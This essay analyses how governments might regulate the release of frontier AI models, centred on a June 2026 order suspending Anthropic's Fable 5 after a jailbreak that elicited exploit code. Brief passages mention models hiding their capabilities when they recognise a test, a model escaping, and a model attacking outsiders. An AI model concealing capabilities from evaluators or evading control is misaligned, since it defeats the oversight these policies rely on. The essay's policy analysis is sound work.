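The government could instead set the charge in advance, using its own estimate. In the release example, a charge of $13 billion, the expected damage on the evaluators' figures, would make the developer wait. But it would be much harder to set a charge that led the developer to run a trial of the right size. An optimistic developer expects the trial to lead to a profitable full release, so it wants to include more people than society would choose. To correct for this, the charge would have to depend on how optimistic the developer is, and the developer could lower the charge by pretending to be more worried than it was.

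Guerreiro and colleagues show that direct rules avoid the problem. The regulator either allows a full release or limits the number of users for a trial, after which it approves or withdraws the system. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes, and in the model this policy produces the best outcome even when the developer can't pay for all the damage. The policy also preserves some of what developers want. Guerreiro and colleagues quote Altman as saying that the only way to deal properly with AI's risks is to "ship product and learn", which a trial allows on a smaller scale.

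However, the model defines the best outcome by society's beliefs, so it can show how to act on the evaluators' estimate but not that this estimate is better than the developer's. It also assumes that the developer can withdraw the system. A company can switch off a chatbot on its own servers, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded or a model that has escaped. Staged release is most useful against harms such as fraud, which grow with the number of users. It is much less useful if one of the first hundred users might make a pathogen, and it doesn't help if a model attacks outsiders before it has any users, as OpenAI's did.

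### What evidence would narrow the dispute

Both sides would benefit from knowing how quickly safety research reduces risk. Gan argues that limits on danger and limits on delay both depend on this rate, which nobody has measured. In Gan's main scenario, keeping the monthly risk near 1% requires researchers to cut the danger from the most advanced model to about a fifty-seventh of what it would otherwise be, which would take about 17 months with all of a company's computing power devoted to safety. A rival would catch up if development took more than 30 months. So if safety research were less than about 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could meet both limits. The scenario relies on the AI Futures Project's judgments, so these numbers illustrate why the measurement matters and shouldn't be read as forecasts.

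Developers could begin measuring how much delay improves safety now. When a company delays training to improve safety, as Anthropic has, outsiders could run the same attacks on its models before and after the delay and publish how many succeeded. If the delay made no difference, a longer one would be harder to justify.

Tests could also bring the two estimates in the release example closer together. Suppose the evaluators' figure is a 1-in-1,000 chance that this model is of a kind that will cause a disaster, and a test catches nine out of ten such models and never fails a safe one. If the model passes, the chance drops to about 1 in 10,000. Passing two more equally good, independent tests would lower it to about 1 in a million, the developer's original estimate.

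Real tests are rarely independent. Häggström warns that a capable model may recognise that it is being tested and hide what it can do. If one dangerous model in ten could pass every test this way, no number of passes would reduce the chance much below 1 in 10,000. The developer and the evaluators would then need to find out whether the model can tell a test from real use before they argue about its score.

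The developer should also supply evidence for its benefits. In a small, supervised trial, hospitals could compare doctors who use the new model with doctors who use the best model already on sale. The difference would show how many people would die because of a 60-day wait, and whether the estimate of 20 a day was credible.

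## Who may enforce, and by what procedure?

Even if further tests confirm the evaluators' estimate and everyone except the developer agrees that the model should wait, not everyone is entitled to stop the release. The resident who fined drivers outside the school chose a sensible speed limit but had no right to collect fines, and a government department can be in much the same position. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, one of them already on general sale. Both sides defended themselves in public, so the episode is a good test of what an enforcer needs besides a sound reason.

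### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. At 5:21 that Friday afternoon, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality.

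Commerce's letter contained no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The concern turned out to be a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

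*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts of the order. David Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the order was a reluctant last resort after Anthropic refused. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only minor flaws. It later reported that every model it tested, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could write the same exploit code. It argued that no company can yet prevent every jailbreak, so a government that recalled models on this basis would halt almost all new releases.

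Anthropic obeyed the order while disputing it. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 came back the next day, after 19 days. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses harmless coding requests more often. It promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, along with staff and computing power for testing them. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, explained that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). Another developer could not tell from this what it would have to do to avoid a similar order.

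### Six conditions for a fair order

A developer has good reason to accept an order, not merely to obey it, if the order has a legal basis, comes with published reasons, rests on evidence that can be challenged, is proportionate, treats rivals equally, and can be appealed.

Officials need a legal basis so that they don't invent their own powers. Commerce probably relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The Act lets the department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for certain exports. Commerce has often sent such letters about chips bound for China, but never one this broad. Rozenshtein finds the legal theory plausible but notes that export law has not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American online software. Someone who uses Fable 5 from Paris never receives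 the model, which stays on Anthropic's servers. In January the House passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that many members doubted it already applied. The government could argue more easily that instructions for a cyberattack are controlled "technology", but that would justify blocking only the instructions, not every foreigner's use of the model.

When officials publish their reasons, the developer learns what to fix, its rivals learn what to avoid, and the public can judge whether the stated reason is the real one. The Commerce Department published neither the order nor its grounds. Keeping the jailbreak method secret was sensible because others might have copied it, but the department had much less apparent reason to withhold how serious a jailbreak must be before it will act.

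The developer must also be able to see the evidence and respond to it before a neutral decision-maker. Anthropic reviewed Amazon's report over the next two weeks, and a review like that allows a developer to give answers such as Anthropic's comparison with other models. But Anthropic was negotiating with the department that had issued the order, and nobody independent decided whether Sacks or Anthropic had described the jailbreak correctly.

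Proportion means a limit should be no heavier than the danger requires. An order against foreigners was an odd response to this danger, because Americans can launch cyberattacks too. It also cut off some of the researchers who might have repaired the safeguards. Commerce could instead have given Anthropic a few days to block the technique and threatened to suspend the model if it didn't. If Sacks is right that Anthropic had already refused to fix the flaw, a suspension is easier to defend. InfoQ (2026) quotes him as hoping Fable would return to general release as soon as Anthropic had dealt with the problem, and the government lifted the order fairly quickly.

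Equal treatment requires the government to apply the same rule to equally dangerous models. Anthropic said GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, yet that model stayed on sale, and the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on comparable models. The administration did ask OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily that month, so Anthropic was not the only company under pressure, although a company can refuse a request more easily than an order.

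The independent appeal owed to an overruled developer must also come quickly enough to matter. The export statute exempts most of Commerce's decisions from the usual court review of agency action. A company can still argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but those grounds are narrower than a claim that it got the facts wrong. Fable 5 eventually went back on sale through a negotiation.

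Officials who fear an imminent cyberattack have good reason to issue the order first and hold a hearing afterwards. But that urgency doesn't justify holding no hearing at all, and it doesn't explain why Commerce had still published no standard when it lifted the controls.

### The dispute over military uses

The missing reasons mattered more because Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. TechYes reports that OpenAI signed a Pentagon deal that Anthropic had resisted, and that Anthropic sued over its designation as a supply-chain risk, alleging that this violated its constitutional rights. The lawsuit was still pending when the Commerce letter arrived. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, celebrated the new order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company.

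His remark doesn't show that Commerce acted out of spite. Amazon's report was a real trigger, and Hegseth doesn't run the Commerce Department. But because the reasons were secret, outsiders could not rule out retaliation. A developer that suspects retaliation has less reason to treat the next order as a judgment about safety.

Anthropic set the limits in the military dispute, so the objection to unaccountable private power applies to it as well. Even someone who shares its view of autonomous weapons may ask why a supplier should decide how an elected government fights. Senator Adam Schiff has been working on a bill to write Anthropic's limits into law, and Senator Elissa Slotkin has introduced one to restrict the military's use of AI for mass surveillance of Americans. Such laws would give the limits public authority and would apply whichever company supplied the model, whereas the Pentagon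 could avoid Anthropic's contract terms by buying from another company.

The Cato Institute complains that companies' duties have multiplied this year while the government's remain undefined. It cites Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's task force on superintelligence, who said that the government would probably use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate". No statute defines cooperation, sets a threshold of danger or requires officials to explain their decisions. Cato fears that a president could call a model dangerous when the real complaint was that it seemed "too woke". Companies can sue, contrary to what Cato suggests, as Anthropic did over the Pentagon's designation, but they will struggle to challenge a decision if they have never seen the reasons for it.

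### Five designs

Days before the order arrived, Amodei had asked for a power to block models. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) sets out options for a federal agency that could fine developers, forbid further releases or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. The agency could act only on listed violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluation that found a significant risk of catastrophe.

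Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed a different body in July. TechCentral reports that he modelled it on Finra, the industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government oversight. AI companies would pay for it, but independent technical experts would hold most of the board seats. At first, developers would submit their models voluntarily for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them to go on sale in the United States.

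The same month, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, US House of Representatives, 2026). It would require the largest developers to hire verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to report it to the commerce secretary, who could then suspend the model. The bill sets almost the same threshold for a catastrophe as the Massachusetts proposal.

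In October, Politico revealed a bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge in Washington, DC, to suspend a model that posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of catastrophe, but the department could not suspend the model on its own.

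Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. Their bill summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes to outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency has rules in place.

None of these proposals is law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Sanders and Casar announced their proposed ban without releasing its full text, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Semafor reported that only a Senate bill from Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, then in draft, had a chance of passing before 2027.

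| | Agency in Anthropic's framework | Hassabis's standards body | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's leaked bill | Sanders–Casar ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal basis** | New statute | None at first, US law later | New statute | New statute | New statute |
| **Published reasons** | Evaluators publish reviews | Published test protocol | Final orders only | Judge's ruling | Not in summary |
| **Evidence open to challenge** | In court | Not specified | Hearing inside Commerce | In court | Not in summary |
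| **Proportion** | Withdrawal only in extreme cases | Review of up to 30 days | Orders expire after 45 or 90 days | Imminent catastrophe only | Pause until the agency is ready |
| **Equal treatment** | Same standard for equally capable models | All frontier models | Same danger test for all | Same danger test for all | Everyone |
| **Appeal** | Fast-track court review | Not specified | Court, after a final order | Judge decides at the start | Not in summary |

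### How soon a court gets involved

The FRONTIER Act would have changed the procedure for the June order. The commerce secretary would normally have had to warn Anthropic and give it a chance to fix the flaw, or explain in writing why there was no time. Congress would have received a copy of the order within three days. At a hearing, the secretary would have had to share all the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supported it.

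The Act's weakness is the delay before judicial review. The secretary can begin by issuing a provisional order that lasts up to 45 days. A developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide, using a hearing officer the secretary chooses. Except on constitutional claims, no court may review the provisional order until the secretary has issued a final one. Fable 5 was offline for 19 days, so Commerce could repeat that episode under the Act and lift its order before any court could consider whether the evidence was good enough.

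amuseonx, an opinion newsletter that is wary of regulation, argues that a small developer might not survive such a wait, because its investors and engineers would leave. This is a fair point about emergency orders, which can reach any company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It has less force against the rest of the bill, since only developers with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a licensed verifier.

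Anthropic's leaked bill removes the wait by making Commerce go to a judge first. That protects developers better, but could delay action by days in an emergency. Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* that Anthropic seems more worried about the government using rules against Anthropic than about whether the government can enforce them against everyone. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI also considers the bill weaker than the FRONTIER Act. But distrust of the president is easy to understand after June, and Bullock notes that someone who takes safety seriously might still want a weaker shutdown power if they didn't trust the president to use it responsibly.

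Anthropic's June framework contains a better compromise. In an emergency the agency could act at once, but its order would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. If the period were a week or two, the government could stop an imminent disaster and the developer would still get a ruling soon enough to matter. Free-speech law already places similar limits on licensing by requiring quick decisions and prompt review.

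### Ways round the rules

The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency section the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But an official could avoid its procedure by giving a different reason, such as keeping technology away from a foreign rival, and using existing export controls. A court would then have to decide whether catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason, which is difficult when the government does not disclose its reasons. Congress could prevent this by applying the same procedure to any federal order that suspends a frontier model, whatever the stated reason.

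Hassabis's body would leave all the government's existing powers in place. The R Street Institute, a think tank, warned after the June order that export controls had become "a standing policy tool" for use against any inconvenient company. Under Hassabis's plan, developers would at least know the tests in advance, and the body would handle flaws found after release through a managed repair process. But the government could still ignore the body's verdict, and so could a developer while testing remained voluntary. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, points out that similar international bodies worked because countries that didn't comply faced consequences. Hassabis could borrow more from Finra, whose disciplinary decisions a stockbroker can appeal to a government agency and then to a court.

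The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing their own transparency, audit or incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. State attorneys general could opt in to enforcing the federal rules instead. Large developers would have a year to publish the safety plans that the Act requires, but the ban on state rules has no matching delay, so for some months they might have no duty to publish a plan.

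Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, found a similar gap in OpenAI's June proposal, which would displace state laws before anyone has agreed how to measure some of the dangers. The proposal would make federal testing compulsory before release, but the testers couldn't block a model, and the developer could go ahead if the testers missed their deadline. If the agency were understaffed, developers could therefore release models before it had finished testing them.

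### What the designs would do in the release example

The developer in the release example would probably escape both emergency powers. Under the leaked bill, a judge would struggle to call a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe "imminent". The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent risk as one that is "present or impending", foreseeable and material, but sets no numerical threshold. The commerce secretary would therefore have more room to act, but would risk losing in court.

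Outside emergencies, verifiers under the Act would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The developer could point to the 20 lives a day its model might save, and the verifier would not have to consider whether the people at risk had agreed. The verifier also couldn't suspend the model. Under Anthropic's framework, an evaluator's finding of "significant risk" would be enough for the agency to seek a ban on deployment. Someone would still have to decide whether a 1 in 1,000 risk is significant, and a legislature that wants the developer to wait should write the threshold into the law.

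A handful of private verifiers could end up deciding how quickly the whole industry moves. Representative Josh Gottheimer wants mandatory government review instead. Khan observes that with only about five frontier companies to examine, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new private profession. After June, though, some developers may prefer an evaluator that doesn't answer to the president.

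The Sanders–Casar ban would certainly stop the release, but it would also stop much else. It defines superintelligence to include any system that can match human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. Some models already on sale arguably fit that description. Its sponsors would punish violations with up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies, so developers need to know exactly what is illegal. The pause also seems disproportionate, because it would end only when the government had set up an agency and written its rules. Developers could not shorten it, and a slow Congress could prolong it for years. Sanders and Casar can reply that some dangers are too great for case-by-case orders. That may justify a ban, but one with such heavy penalties needs a clearer definition and a quick way to test whether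 a system falls under it.

### Developers in other countries

Hassabis wants his tests to cover every frontier model on the American market, wherever its developer is based. The FRONTIER Act also covers companies in "foreign commerce". OpenAI's American staff can vote against a legislator who treats the company unfairly, but the staff in China of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, can't. People endangered by a foreign model likewise have no vote in the country that lets its developer build it.

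**Market access** is the easiest ground to defend. A country that tests its own companies' models may require the same of foreign companies that want to sell there. A foreign company can stay out of that market, but it may still object to how the country applies the rule. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand challenged an American ban on shrimp from countries that didn't make their fleets use nets with escape hatches for sea turtles. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's appeals body accepted the aim of protecting turtles but faulted the procedure. American officials had negotiated seriously with some countries but not with these four, and had given applicants no hearing, written reasons or appeal. The United States changed its practice, and the appeals body upheld the ban in 2001. Fair procedure can answer much of foreigners' complaint, even though they still have no vote on the rule.

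A country cannot use market access to constrain a developer that sells nothing there. Its government may instead appeal to **harm that crosses borders**. In 1941 an international tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter in Trail, British Columbia, that had damaged land in Washington State, and it imposed controls on the smelter. The principle fits a model that helps someone start a pandemic or attack a foreign hospital's network. But the tribunal required clear and convincing evidence of serious injury, which a disputed chance of a future disaster does not provide. It also could rule only because Canada had agreed to the arbitration. Countries sometimes also apply their own laws to foreign conduct that harms people at home. They may seize a foreign developer's local assets to collect a fine, but they need the other government's permission to send officers to close its data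 centre abroad.

A third argument relies on **the right to life**, which obliges states to protect people as well as to refrain from killing them. In 1993 methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people living beside it, two years after experts had warned the authorities of the danger. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) that the state had violated the right to life by failing to act. A government that ignores evaluators' warnings about a model could face a similar accusation from its citizens.

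The duty may extend to people abroad. In 2018 the UN Human Rights Committee said that governments must regulate companies on their territory whose activities foreseeably and directly threaten lives elsewhere. On that view, the United States owes the farmer in Malawi some protection from American developers, and China owes Americans some protection from Chinese ones. But the committee's interpretation isn't binding. The United States denies that the underlying treaty covers people outside its territory, and China has never ratified it. A government that accepts the duty must still decide which limits would satisfy it.

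A treaty would avoid many of these problems. If governments agreed on common limits, each could impose them on its own developers, even if those developers objected. However, a treaty doesn't bind states that stay out. Sanders and Casar would seek international agreements but would also use export controls, which don't need the consent of the countries they affect, to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world.

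### A coalition of a few

Amodei's plan begins with democracies, which would coordinate their rules and share advanced chips with trusted partners while keeping the chips from adversaries. In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Jordan Ryan (2026) objects that a pathogen made with AI would not stop at the coalition's borders. A coalition can't inspect laboratories in countries it shuts out, and it can't expect obedience from people who had no part in writing its rules. Many developing countries would suffer badly in a catastrophe because their health systems and cyber defences are weak. Yet Ryan finds that Amodei mentions them only as possible recipients of benefits. The nuclear age produced alliances, but also the Non-Proliferation Treaty and international inspections, in which rivals took part.

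The nuclear comparison supports broad institutions less than Ryan suggests. The treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons that it forbids to its other members, and India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. Ryan himself recalls that talks on biological weapons inspections collapsed in 2001, after a decade of work, when the United States rejected the draft. He sensibly concludes that governments should start designing AI inspections early. But developers could release many models during ten years of talks, and the people at risk have a claim to some protection in the meantime.

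The strength of the complaint about legitimacy depends on what the coalition does. Its members need nobody's permission to restrain their own companies or to test what enters their own markets. They need a better justification when they use their control of chips to decide what other countries may build. A single seller that refuses to supply chips leaves its customers free to go elsewhere, but if the coalition controls nearly all the supply, its refusal works much like a prohibition. Countries subject to it would have the same complaint that Pettit's colonists had against Parliament, however good the coalition's intentions.

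A coalition could reduce that complaint without waiting for everyone to agree. It could publish its safety standards, admit any country that meets them, and give the countries most exposed to biological and cyber attacks a say in setting them, as Ryan recommends. Decisions about access to models need similar safeguards. TechCentral notes that Hassabis's plan gives African governments no voice in the body that would decide which models reach their markets. Commerce aimed its June order at foreign nationals. Those abroad abruptly lost a tool they had paid for, and they could not vote against the officials responsible. Whatever body next holds that power should let the developer, foreign users and their governments see its reasons and challenge its decisions.
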